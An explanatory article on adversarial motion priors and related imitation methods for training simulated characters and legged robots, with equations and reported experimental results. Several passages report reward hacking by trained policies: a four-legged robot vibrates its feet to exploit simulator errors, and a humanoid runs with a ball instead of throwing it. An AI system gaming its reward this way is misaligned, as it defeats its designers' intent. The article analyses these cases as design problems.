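# Specifying how a task is done through motion priors learned from demonstration

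## Why is rewarding the outcome not enough to say how a task is done?

A motion prior is a model, learned from recorded movement, that scores how well new movement matches the recordings. Roboticists and animators use such models when they train walking robots and simulated characters by reinforcement learning, in which a program gets better at a task through trial and error. The designer writes a reward for what the robot or character should achieve, such as reaching a target, and the recordings show how it should move on the way there. The recordings are needed because the reward specifies little about how to move.

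### Reinforcement learning in brief

Textbooks call the learner an agent. At every step the agent is in some state, a list of numbers that describes its situation, and it takes an action. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained a simulated humanoid to run, kick and turn cartwheels. Its state was 197 numbers, mostly the positions, rotations and speeds of its body parts. It acted thirty times a second, and each action was 36 numbers that set target angles for its joints.

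A policy is the rule that turns a state into probabilities over actions, and in nearly all recent work it is a neural network. After each action the simulator returns a new state and a reward, a single number for how good that step was. The return adds these numbers up over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected and lowers the probability of actions that led to a lower one. Anything the reward omits does not affect this calculation.

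A policy also has a state distribution, which is how often it visits each state. Two policies can collect the same return with very different state distributions, and that difference is a good part of what people mean by how a task is done.

### The same score for different behaviour

In a tennis return, an example from *FMP* (Cheng, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026), a reward for where the ball lands does not specify the approach, the preparation of the swing or the follow-through. Suppose the agent earns 1 point when the ball lands near a mark and 0 otherwise. One policy steps across, turns and swings. Another stands flat-footed and hits the ball with a stiff arm, and a third throws itself to the ground and hits from there. If each lands nine balls in ten near the mark, each averages 0.9 points, so the reward doesn't distinguish them. If the third policy lands 91 in a hundred instead, training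 moves towards the dive.

Tennis is only an illustration here, because the policies that Cheng and colleagues trained on the task reward alone hit just 8% of the balls. Their walking experiments are better evidence. They trained policies for a humanoid robot either to reach a goal position or to follow steering commands, with and without a motion prior, and all of the policies completed the tasks about equally well. The team then used the Fréchet distance to measure how far the set of generated motions was from the recorded set, on a scale where 1 is the distance between samples of the recordings. Policies trained on the task reward alone stopped and turned abruptly, and scored 233 for goal reaching and 193 for steering. Policies trained with the team's own prior scored 5.4 and 4.0.

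A policy rewarded only for the outcome can also succeed more often than one that must imitate a demonstration. In *DeepMimic*, Peng and colleagues trained a humanoid to hit a target about three metres away with a ball, which was fixed to its hand until a set moment in the episode. A policy that had to hit the target while imitating a baseball pitch succeeded in 75% of trials. A policy trained on the task reward alone succeeded in 93%, by running towards the target with the ball. Demonstrations do not always reduce performance, however. On a second task, kicking a target, the policy with a demonstration succeeded in 99% of trials and the policy without one in only 55%. The recorded kick seems to have helped the agent find a good strategy.

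Reward hacking means earning a high written reward in a way that fails to do what the reward's designers wanted. Whether running with the ball counts depends on whether they wanted a throw or only wanted the ball to reach the target, which the written reward doesn't specify. A robot dog that vibrated its feet instead of walking is a clearer case.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, put the distinction into the reward itself:

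$$r = w^{G} r^{G} + w^{S} r^{S}$$

Here $r^{G}$ is the task reward, which scores what the agent achieves, and $r^{S}$ is the style reward, which scores how it moves. The weights set their relative importance. A task reward can be fairly simple to write, but a style reward is much harder. Before motion priors, designers had tried three ways of specifying style.

### Describing good movement by hand

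Designers have encouraged natural movement by adding reward terms for symmetry, stability and low effort. Peng and colleagues point out that such terms improve realism but do not suit every behaviour, and that the designer may have to rebalance them for each new task. For example, a symmetry term that makes a walk look more natural would penalise a tennis forehand, which is asymmetric.

Better learning algorithms have not removed this labour either. Wang, Mungai and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, report that complex skills with a lot of physical contact still often require heavy reward shaping and many rounds of revision to avoid unintended behaviour.

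With recorded movement, the designer doesn't have to define naturalness. The usual source is motion capture. In *RoboMoCap*, Deshmukh, Tung and colleagues (2026) used infrared cameras to record 14 people wearing suits with 53 reflective markers. They collected over 200 hours of movement, at 120 frames a second, in an area seven metres square. Software then fitted a model of the human body to the markers, with a median error of about 5 millimetres. Most research has used smaller datasets, such as LAFAN1, a popular collection with 4.6 hours of movement from five people. A clip used as a demonstration is called a reference motion, whether an actor performed it or an animator drew it.

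### Copying the demonstrator's actions

Behavioural cloning imitates a demonstrator by training a policy on recorded pairs of states and actions to predict the action from the state. Motion capture does not provide the actions, because the cameras record where the body was but not the forces or commands that moved it.

Cloned policies drift even when the demonstrations include the expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The policy trains only on states that the expert visited. Once it errs, it may land in a state that the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, and the next error takes it further away. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the expert's states, it can make as many as $T^{2}\epsilon$ mistakes when it runs for $T$ steps. With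 an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 100 steps, a little over three seconds of humanoid control, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to $T$, provided the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method. But it requires an expert who can label new states, and recorded motion clips don't show what the actor would have done in the position of a robot halfway through a fall.

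Later theory suggests that compounding error is a worse problem for robots. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that the error appears fairly mild when the agent chooses among discrete options. Joint angles, however, are continuous. With continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with episode length even if the physical system is stable, according to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025). Expert data that covers the possible states well avoids the problem, but a few seconds of one person walking is unlikely to provide that coverage.

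### Following a clip

Motion tracking avoids both difficulties. It rewards the agent for matching the poses in the reference motion, and reinforcement learning finds the actions. Because the agent practises in the states it reaches, training can also correct its behaviour in those states.

*DeepMimic*, the standard example, uses an imitation reward with four parts: joint rotations (weight 0.65), joint velocities (0.1), the positions of hands and feet (0.15) and the body's centre of mass (0.1). Each part equals 1 for a perfect match and falls off exponentially with the squared error. If one hand is 10 centimetres out of place and the other hand and the feet are exact, the hands-and-feet part drops to $\exp(-40 \times 0.1^{2})$, or about 0.67. A phase variable, which runs from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, determines which frame the agent should match at each moment. For tasks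 with a goal, Peng and colleagues weighted imitation at 0.7 and the task at 0.3.

A high tracking score does not guarantee the right movement either. The team normally started each training episode at a random point in the clip, so the agent practiced the middle of a backflip before it had learned to jump. When every episode started at the beginning of the clip, the policy never learned to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, yet its return was 0.73, compared with 0.79 for the policy trained with random starts.

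The larger limit is the reliance on a clip. The phase advances at a fixed rate, so the agent cannot delay a movement to suit events. Rewarding the agent for matching whichever of several clips fitted best worked for a handful of similar walks and turns, but with clips as different as a sideflip and a frontflip, the policy could end up imitating only some of them. Larger collections usually need a separate planner to select the clip, and the quality of its choices then limits how well the agent performs.

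Tracking has improved a great deal since 2018. One policy can now follow a wide range of motions, but it typically still needs a reference motion while it runs. For the tennis return, something must choose a forehand or a backhand and time the swing to meet the ball. Wang and colleagues add that tracking policies are often brittle outside the situations in their demonstrations.

### From a human body to a robot's

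A motion recorded from a person also has to be converted into one that fits the robot's body, a step called retargeting. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) lists differences between humans and humanoid robots, including bone length, range of joint motion and mass distribution. Its method pairs up body parts, aligns the two bodies in a rest pose and scales each part separately. It then solves for joint angles that bring the robot's parts as close as possible to the scaled positions and orientations without exceeding the joints' limits.

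Errors in the conversion can make a policy fail. The team trained tracking policies on 21 motion sequences, each retargeted by four methods. The choice of method made almost no difference for 14 of the sequences. But in two long dances, one widely used method had placed parts of the robot below the floor, by 60 centimetres in one case. Policies trained on that version almost never finished the dance, while those trained on the other three versions nearly always did.

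A retargeting method that follows the human more closely can also produce less physically plausible motion. Deshmukh and colleagues compared three methods on about 18 hours of movement. The method that kept body parts nearest to their intended positions, within 35 millimetres on average, succeeded on 54% of clips by the team's feasibility measure, while the one with the largest positional error, 174 millimetres, succeeded on 80%. A policy that imitates retargeted data therefore imitates the effects of the conversion software as well as the human's movement.

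### Measuring closeness

Tracking compares one pose with another. A looser aim, to move in the general way that the recordings show, calls for a comparison between distributions. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If an agent picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and a demonstrator picks it with probability $q_i$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

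and the unit is the nat. Say the demonstrator plays 90% forehands and 10% backhands, while the agent plays half of each. The divergence of the agent from the demonstrator is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, about 0.51 nats. Swapping the two gives 0.37, so the measure is not symmetric, and the direction has practical consequences. An agent that plays only forehands departs from this demonstrator by a mere 0.11 nats. An agent that even occasionally plays a stroke the demonstrator never plays has an infinite divergence. A designer who penalises divergence in this direction thus comes down hard on novelty and is lenient about omission.

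Designers can use such a penalty to keep a policy close to a trusted one. Adversarial motion priors also compare distributions, but they use a network trained to distinguish recorded movement from the agent's.

Most of these methods began as ways to make characters look right, but the throwing experiment suggests that demonstrations might also limit the strategies an agent uses to reach a goal, even ones its designers never thought of. The recorded pitch steered training away from running at the target, without anyone having to foresee that strategy or write a rule against it. However, the success rate fell by 18 percentage points, and the running might well have come back if the task had been weighted more heavily.

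## How do motion clips become a reward?

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) turns motion clips into a reward by training a second neural network, the discriminator, alongside the policy. The discriminator learns to distinguish recorded movement from the agent's, and the agent receives a higher style reward the more its movement resembles the recordings. Peng and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 for simulated characters, and roboticists have since applied it to four-legged robots and humanoids. AMP adapts an older algorithm that imitates a demonstrator's actions.

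### Generative adversarial imitation learning

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) aims to train a policy that copies an expert from a small set of recorded states and actions, without being given a reward or asking the expert for more data. Inverse reinforcement learning, an existing approach, infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. Many such methods are slow because they rerun reinforcement learning each time they revise the inferred reward.

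Their theory describes a policy $\pi$ by its occupancy measure, which counts how often the policy visits each state $s$ and takes each action $a$ there, with later visits counting less:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so an agent that matches the expert's measure has copied the expert's policy. Ho and Ermon proved that inverse reinforcement learning leads to this match if it places no restriction on the inferred reward. An algorithm can therefore match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without searching for a reward that explains it.

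In practice, however, an exact match is a bad target. A few recordings cover only a tiny part of a large environment, so nearly every state-action pair has a recorded frequency of zero. An agent that had to match those zeros could never enter a state that the expert happened not to visit during recording.

Ho and Ermon took a softer comparison from generative adversarial networks, a technique for generating images. One network generates images, a second learns to tell them from real photographs, and the first trains to make that harder. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the policy replaces the image generator. The discriminator $D$ reads a state and an action and outputs the probability that they came from the demonstrations. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels; the version here is the one that Peng and colleagues adopted.) Training minimises the discriminator's loss,

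$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\log D(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over samples from the demonstrations or from the policy. The policy's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$. A step that the discriminator rates as 10% likely to be the expert's earns 0.11, one that it rates as 50% likely earns 0.69, and one that it rates as 90% likely earns 2.30. The two networks train in alternation.

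If the discriminator is as accurate as possible, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the sum of their KL divergences from their average. For the tennis demonstrator who plays 90% forehands and the agent that plays half forehands and half backhands, the average is 70% forehands and the divergence is 0.20 nats. Unlike the KL divergence of the agent from the demonstrator, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite when the agent plays a stroke that the demonstrator never plays, because the average includes that stroke.

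Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations from policies that they had first trained on a known reward. On the hardest task, controlling a three-dimensional humanoid, behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, Reacher. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the reward.

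### Scoring movement without the actions

GAIL requires the demonstrator's actions, which motion capture does not record. Peng and colleagues therefore followed earlier work in which the discriminator's input is a transition, made up of a state $s$ and the next state $s'$. They found that the discriminator still provides a useful training signal, even though a human's transitions may be physically impossible for a character with a different body.

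They also changed the loss. GAIL's discriminator ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Once the discriminator separates the two kinds of movement easily, its outputs sit on the flat parts, where a slightly better movement and a slightly worse one get nearly the same score. AMP drops the sigmoid and trains the discriminator by least squares to output 1 for recorded transitions and −1 for the policy's:

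$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[(D(s,s') - 1)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[(D(s,s') + 1)^2\right]$$

A second formula converts the score into the style reward:

$$r^S = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D(s,s') - 1)^2\right]$$

A score of 1 gives a reward of 1, a score of 0 gives 0.75, and a score of −1 or lower gives 0. The reward also falls for scores above 1, to 0.94 at a score of 1.5. The scaling keeps the reward between 0 and 1, a range that earlier systems for training simulated characters also used.

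### What the discriminator reads

The discriminator receives only part of the state at the start and end of each transition: the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. The positions and pelvis velocities are relative to the character's position and heading, so a walk to the north gets the same score as an identical walk to the east.

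The discriminator receives no information about the task, such as the target's location or the commanded speed, so nobody has to label the clips by task, and designers can use the same clips for many tasks. Its input covers only two neighbouring moments, a thirtieth of a second apart, so it scores very short pieces of movement.

The choice of inputs affects what the agent learns. When Peng and colleagues removed joint velocities from the inputs, a character that was supposed to roll along the ground could end up holding one fixed pose there instead. It rolled when the velocities were included, even though two successive poses should be enough to work out how fast each joint is moving.

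### Keeping the training stable

Adversarial training is unstable because each network trains against another that keeps changing. Peng and colleagues attribute part of this instability to slopes in the discriminator's score. If the score slopes upward at a recorded movement, a slightly exaggerated version scores higher than the recording. The policy then learns to exaggerate, the discriminator learns to score the exaggeration lower, and the policy moves back toward the recording.

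AMP counters this with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

$$\frac{w^{\text{gp}}}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\left[\left\| \nabla_{\phi} D(\phi) \right\|^2\right]$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the discriminator's input features, and $\nabla_\phi D$ is the gradient of its score with respect to them. The penalty, with weight $w^{\text{gp}} = 10$, pushes this gradient towards zero at the recorded movements, so the policy gains little by going beyond them.

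The team trained policies with and without the penalty on single clips, and found that it mattered more than any other component they removed. Without it, performance rose and fell sharply during training and the final movements had visible flaws. The penalty also made training much faster for many of the skills. The evidence is learning curves and videos, so there is no single figure for the size of the effect. The penalty helps explain why AMP produced better movement than earlier adversarial methods, which had fallen well short of motion tracking.

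A replay buffer also stabilizes the discriminator's training. The buffer stores the policy's latest 100,000 transitions, and the discriminator trains on samples from it, which reduces the risk of overfitting to the newest batch. At 4,096 transitions per iteration, the buffer covers roughly the last 24 versions of the policy.

Each episode starts from a state drawn at random from all the clips, as in *DeepMimic*. For most tasks, the episode ends early if anything but a foot touches the ground, though this rule doesn't apply to movements such as rolling and getting up.

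### One training iteration

Suppose a humanoid must run in a given direction at 3 metres per second. In each iteration, the current policy first controls the humanoid in the simulator for 4,096 steps, a little over two minutes of movement.

The character earns two rewards at each step. The task reward for this exercise is $\exp(-0.25\,(v^* - v)^2)$, where $v^*$ is the target speed and $v$ is the character's speed in the target direction. At 2 metres per second, the task reward is 0.78. For the style reward, the program extracts features from the old and new states and passes them to the discriminator. If the discriminator's score is −0.5, the style reward is $1 - 0.25 \times 1.5^2$, or 0.44. Peng and colleagues weighted both rewards by 0.5 in all their tasks, so the total for this step is 0.61. The program records this total and adds the transition to the replay buffer.

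Next, the discriminator trains on batches of 256 transitions from the clips and 256 from the buffer. The update lowers the least-squares loss and the gradient penalty together.

Finally, the policy trains on the rewards recorded at the start of the iteration, which the discriminator produced before its latest update. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected return from each state as a baseline for judging each action. The algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimisation, limits how far the policy can change at once.

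The discriminator affects the policy only through one score per step. In image generation, the generator can learn directly from the discriminator's gradients because the calculations connecting the two networks are differentiable. AMP has a physics simulator between the policy and the discriminator, so the policy has to learn by trial and error which joint commands raise the score. Each policy trained for 100 to 300 million steps (24,000 to 73,000 iterations), equivalent to 39 to 116 days of simulated movement. Training took 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

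### What the reward measures

The loss determines which score the discriminator should give to each transition. Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be how often a transition occurs in the clips and $p_{\text{policy}}$ how often the policy makes it. Leaving out the gradient penalty, this transition contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(D-1)^2 + p_{\text{policy}}(D+1)^2$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best possible score:

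$$D = \frac{p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}$$

Putting this score into the reward formula gives

$$r^S = 1 - \left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}} + p_{\text{policy}}}\right)^2$$

The fraction is the policy's share of all occurrences of that transition, with the policy and the clips weighted equally. If the policy makes the transition a third as often as it occurs in the clips, the fraction is one quarter and the reward is about 0.94. If the two are equally frequent, the fraction is one half and the reward is 0.75. If the policy makes the transition three times as often, the fraction is three quarters and the reward is about 0.44. If the transition never occurs in the clips, the reward is 0.

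The style reward is therefore low for movements that the policy makes too often compared with the clips and high for those that it makes too rarely. Even a natural walk can receive a low reward if the clips contain little walking.

The reward for a given movement also changes as the policy changes. Suppose a step makes up 1% of the clips and 3% of the agent's movement, so that it earns 0.44. If training reduces the step's share of the agent's movement to 0.5%, the same step earns 0.89. By contrast, a task reward for speed gives the same amount for 2 metres per second throughout training.

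Against the best discriminator, a policy that matches the clips perfectly earns 0.75 on every transition, and no policy can average more. Let $u = p_{\text{data}}/p_{\text{policy}}$, so that the reward is $1 - 1/(1+u)^2$. Averaged over the policy's own transitions, $u$ is at most 1. Because $1/(1+u)^2$ is a convex function, its average is then at least one quarter, and it equals one quarter only when $u$ is 1 throughout. With a perfect match, the discriminator also can't distinguish the policy's transitions from the clips. In GAIL it then outputs one half for everything and, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, carries no information. The AMP equivalent is a score of 0 for everything. The discriminator at the end of a successful run is therefore a poor measure of another policy's movement, and Cheng and colleagues note that designers have to train a new one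 for every policy. Later methods avoid this by training a prior in advance and freezing it.

The tennis example shows how the reward treats different departures from the data. If the demonstrator plays 90% forehands and the agent plays half of each stroke, the agent earns 0.87 for a forehand and 0.31 for a backhand, an average of 0.59, and training moves it towards forehands. If it overshoots and plays only forehands, it averages 0.72, which is only 0.03 below a perfect match. A backhand would now earn the full reward of 1, but the agent won't receive it unless it tries one. This is one way a policy can settle on a few of the recorded behaviours and ignore the rest, a failure known as mode collapse. An agent that kept the right mix of forehands and backhands but spent a tenth of its shots on a stroke the demonstrator never plays would average 0.70, about twice as far below a perfect match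 as the agent that plays only forehands.

All these figures assume a perfect discriminator and unlimited data. The walking clip that Peng and colleagues used lasts 1.3 seconds, or about 39 control steps. A simulated character will never reproduce any of those 39 transitions exactly, so the formula, taken literally, would give it a reward of 0 at every step. A real discriminator is a smooth function that gives similar scores to similar movements, so a close match still gets some reward. How close it has to be depends on the network, its training and the gradient penalty, and can't be calculated from the formula.

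### Copying a single clip

Peng and colleagues first tested how closely a policy copies a single clip when it trains on the style reward alone. They aligned the character and the recording at the pelvis and measured the average distance, in metres, between corresponding joints. Since AMP does not fix which frame the character should match at each moment, they stretched and compressed the timing to align the two motions before measuring, so the measure ignores differences in tempo. For comparison, they also trained policies with the tracking method from *DeepMimic*.

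| Motion | Length of clip (s) | Error with motion tracking (m) | Error with AMP (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1.30 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Run | 0.80 | 0.028 | 0.075 |
| Spin-kick | 1.28 | 0.042 | 0.058 |
| Back-flip | 1.75 | 0.076 | 0.150 |
| Side-flip | 2.44 | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Front-flip | 1.65 | 0.278 | 0.425 |

Tracking was more accurate than AMP on 18 of the 20 motions tested, which included those of a simulated dog and a Tyrannosaurus. AMP was more accurate on the side-flip and a spin. The gaps were often only a few centimetres, and AMP used neither a hand-designed measure of pose error nor a clock to set where in the clip the character should be.

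On the front-flip, the character learned to shuffle forwards without flipping, because shuffling kept it from falling. Tracking methods can discourage this by ending an episode when the pose strays too far from the current frame of the clip, but AMP has no current frame. In *MimicKit*, a software collection of imitation methods, Peng (2025) still describes AMP as more likely than tracking to get stuck in such behaviour on very dynamic movements, and recommends tracking for applications that need a precise copy of one motion.

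AMP's advantage appears when there are many clips and the character also has a task to perform. A humanoid learned to follow changing directions and speeds using 56 clips of eight people walking, jogging and running, a little over seven minutes of motion. It walked at about 1 metre per second, jogged at about 2.5 and ran at about 4.5, and earned 0.90 of the maximum task return. It switched between gaits even though nobody had labelled them or programmed the transitions. The variety in the clips was essential, since policies trained only on walking clips could not reach the higher speeds.

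Policies can also combine recorded behaviours in ways that no clip contains. In one experiment, the character had to walk in a given direction while holding its hand at a given height, and the clips showed people walking or waving but never both. The trained policy earned 0.89 of the maximum reward on each part of the task. Policies trained on only one kind of clip did well on one part and much worse on the other. Those trained only on walking clips earned 0.31 for waving, and those trained only on waving clips followed the direction with a clumsy shuffle. A perfect discriminator would have given walking and waving together a style reward of zero. Either the actual discriminator must have given the combination some reward, or the task reward outweighed the style reward, but the experiment does not show which. Some of the combined movements still looked unnatural, especially with the hand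 held high.

### What humanoid researchers have kept and changed

Humanoid papers from 2026 still use much of the 2021 recipe. *Humanoid Dodgeball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained robots to dodge flying balls with the same least-squares loss, labels and reward formula. Its discriminators received much less information than the original, only the joint positions at two successive steps. It used four discriminators, each trained on clips of people dodging in one direction, and at every step the program picked the one that matched how the robot needed to move. With a single discriminator, the robot rarely dodged forwards, was hit more often and fell more often. This fits the tennis example, in which the style reward barely penalises an agent that drops one of the recorded behaviours. In 30 trials on a real robot, the full system dodged 22 balls.

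*ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the kind of movement data used. It keeps AMP's loss, reward formula, gradient penalty and replay buffer, but its discriminator reads physical quantities, such as momentum and the force under each foot, over a short window of time. The reference data came from an optimiser that computed efficient walking and running for a simplified model of the robot, so no human performed the movements. The discriminator also receives the commanded velocity, which AMP deliberately left out, because the same forces can be right for one command and wrong for another. In simulation, the robot withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than an AMP-trained robot did, by the team's threshold of 80% success, and recovered in about half the time. Because these inputs describe resistance to pushes, the result supports choosing the discriminator's inputs to suit the purpose, but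 it provides little evidence about whether the walk looks more human.

The name AMP no longer identifies a particular loss. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) describes the original AMP as a classifier with a sigmoid and labels of 1 and 0, but that is GAIL's loss, which Peng and colleagues replaced. The paper also treats the gradient penalty as optional. In *DAMP*, Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026) keep least squares but use labels of ½ and −½, and apply the penalty at points between recorded and generated movements. Their paper prints the reward as $\max(0, 1 - D/4)$, which would give the robot a higher reward for moving less like the recordings. This is probably a misprint that omits the square.

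Later systems also add more terms to the simple sum of one task reward and one style reward. Shen and colleagues combine the style reward with 14 hand-written terms, which cover things like energy use, collisions and the time each foot spends in the air. The dodging system has 18 terms, including the style reward. Many of the extra terms protect the hardware, because real motors have limits that a simulated character can ignore. Designers still describe good movement partly by hand, but the style reward may save them work. *T-GMP* (2026), a system for walking on varied terrain, reports that including the style reward made the results much less sensitive to the weights on the other terms.

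*PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that the discriminator can become too good too early in training. Retargeted clips often contain small physical errors, such as a foot that slides while it should be planted or sinks slightly into the floor. A simulated robot cannot reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can use them to identify the recordings without learning anything about style. The policy then gets a low reward whatever it does, and has little to learn from.

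Their remedy replaces the fixed clips. One policy learns to track the clips in the simulator while a second learns the task, and the discriminator compares the movements of the two. Both obey the same physics, so the tell-tale errors disappear. The team went back to the sigmoid and GAIL's loss, applied the gradient penalty to both sets of movements and let the discriminator read three successive moments. The number that enters the sigmoid then has a direct meaning, because for the best discriminator it equals

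$$z = \ln \frac{p_{\text{tracking}}}{p_{\text{task}}}$$

where $p_{\text{tracking}}$ and $p_{\text{task}}$ are how often the tracking policy and the task policy visit a state. Using $z$ as the reward penalises the KL divergence of the task policy from the tracking policy. Because $z$ can become hugely negative, the team cut it off at −2 and rescaled it, so that a perfect match earns 0.5 and any state that the task policy visits more than about seven times as often as the tracking policy earns nothing.

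In tests on 12 single clips, the *PDM* discriminator separated the two sets of movements less sharply than AMP's on every clip. Zhang and colleagues report a lower tracking error than AMP's on only 7 of the 12, with the largest improvements on cartwheels and kicks and little or none on running and walking. When they removed random variation from the tracking policy's actions, the discriminator again separated the two sets easily, even though the movements were physically possible. When they added too much variation, the tracking policy could no longer perform the motion. The method did better on harder tasks with very simple task rewards. A real robot climbed a box 40% higher than the one in the reference motion, while a policy trained with AMP on the same clips and rewards failed to learn the climb even in simulation.

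Some groups have stopped using a discriminator. In *HuMBLE*, a project of the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training is sensitive to reward scale and discriminator design, and that a learned style reward lets designers control the result only indirectly. They first train a policy to track human motion, then train a smaller one to imitate it given only a steering command. Further reinforcement learning widens the range of commands, with continued training on tracking the human data to preserve the style. The resulting policies walked on three models of humanoid robot. The team mainly compared them with a policy trained without human data, so the results show that natural walking does not require a discriminator, but not how well a policy trained with one would have performed.

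## Does a motion prior stop a robot from exploiting its reward?

A motion prior can stop a robot from exploiting its reward if the exploit looks unlike the recorded movement. In the first clear test, *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) trained Unitree's four-legged A1 robot in simulation to move at commanded speeds. When the researchers rewarded it only for matching those speeds, it vibrated its feet against the ground instead of walking. When they added a prior learned from 4.5 seconds of dog movement, it walked. It also walked with a long list of hand-written reward terms, but the prior required less manual design and the robot used less energy with it.

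### Vibrating instead of walking

The task reward scored how closely the robot matched a commanded velocity $v^*$ and turning rate $\omega^*$:

$$r^G = w_v \exp(-\|v^* - v\|) + w_\omega \exp(-|\omega^* - \omega|)$$

The commands ranged from 1 metre per second backwards to 2 forwards, and included some sideways movement and turning. Nothing in the formula concerns the legs.

A policy trained on this reward alone shook the robot's legs at high speed and with large torques, so that the feet struck the ground hard. The simulator models such contacts inaccurately, and the policy exploited the errors to move the robot. Its average speed was within 0.02 metres per second of every command tested, closer overall than either of the policies that walked. But it was useless for controlling a real A1, and the team never ran it on one, because the movements were violent enough to damage the robot.

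The hand-written alternative, taken from an earlier system by other roboticists, added 13 style terms to the two speed terms. Most of the 13 penalise behaviour that had emerged when rewards specified too little: bouncing, tilting, high torques, sudden changes of command, collisions, hard footfalls and joints at their limits. One term rewards long steps. A designer has to choose each weight, and the weights range from 10 for exceeding a joint limit to 0.00000025 for joint acceleration, partly because the terms have different units.

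The team used AMP's loss and reward formula unchanged for the prior. The clips showed a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning in place, and the team retargeted them to the A1. They weighted the style reward at 0.65 and the task reward at 0.35. They trained 5,280 simulated robots in parallel for 16 hours on one graphics card, which gave about 4.2 years of simulated movement.

A rough calculation shows why vibrating no longer earned more reward than walking. Suppose the task reward has a maximum of 1. A vibrating policy that follows its commands perfectly but gets no style reward earns 0.35 per step. A walking policy might have a style reward of 0.75, the value for a perfect match with the clips, and move 0.08 metres per second too slowly, which reduces its task reward to 0.92. It earns $0.65 \times 0.75 + 0.35 \times 0.92$, or 0.81 per step. Switching from walking to vibrating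 would gain 0.03 from the task term and lose 0.49 from the style term. At these weights, the prior discourages the exploit but does not rule it out.

### Energy use under the three rewards

The team compared the policies by their cost of transport, a standard measure of how much energy a robot or animal uses to move its own weight over a distance:

$$\text{CoT} = \frac{\sum_{\text{motors}} \max(0,\, \tau \dot{\theta})}{W v}$$

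Here $\tau$ is a motor's torque, $\dot{\theta}$ is how fast it turns, $W$ is the robot's weight and $v$ is its speed. The numerator is the mechanical power the motors put into the movement. The result has no units, so it can be used to compare robots of different sizes. At a cost of transport of 1, moving ten metres takes as much work as lifting the robot ten metres. The formula leaves out the heat the motors waste, so the actual drain on the battery is higher.

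| | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average speed (m/s)** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Motion prior | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| **Cost of transport** | | | | |
| Task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Motion prior | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

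At the slowest commanded speed, the vibrating robot used as much energy to travel ten metres as lifting it 140 metres would take. The hand-written terms removed nearly all of this waste, achieving 92% to 96% of the prior's reduction, depending on the speed.

The prior's policy then used 21% to 32% less energy than the hand-written one. It moved a little slower than commanded at every speed, while the hand-written policy moved a little faster. This speed difference explains little of the energy saving, because the prior's highest cost of transport at any speed (1.12) is well below the hand-written policy's lowest (1.37).

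The experiment therefore shows that a few seconds of dog movement replaced 13 terms that engineers had written and weighted by hand, but not that a prior was necessary to stop the exploit. Some manual choices remain, including the clips, the retargeting and the weight on style.

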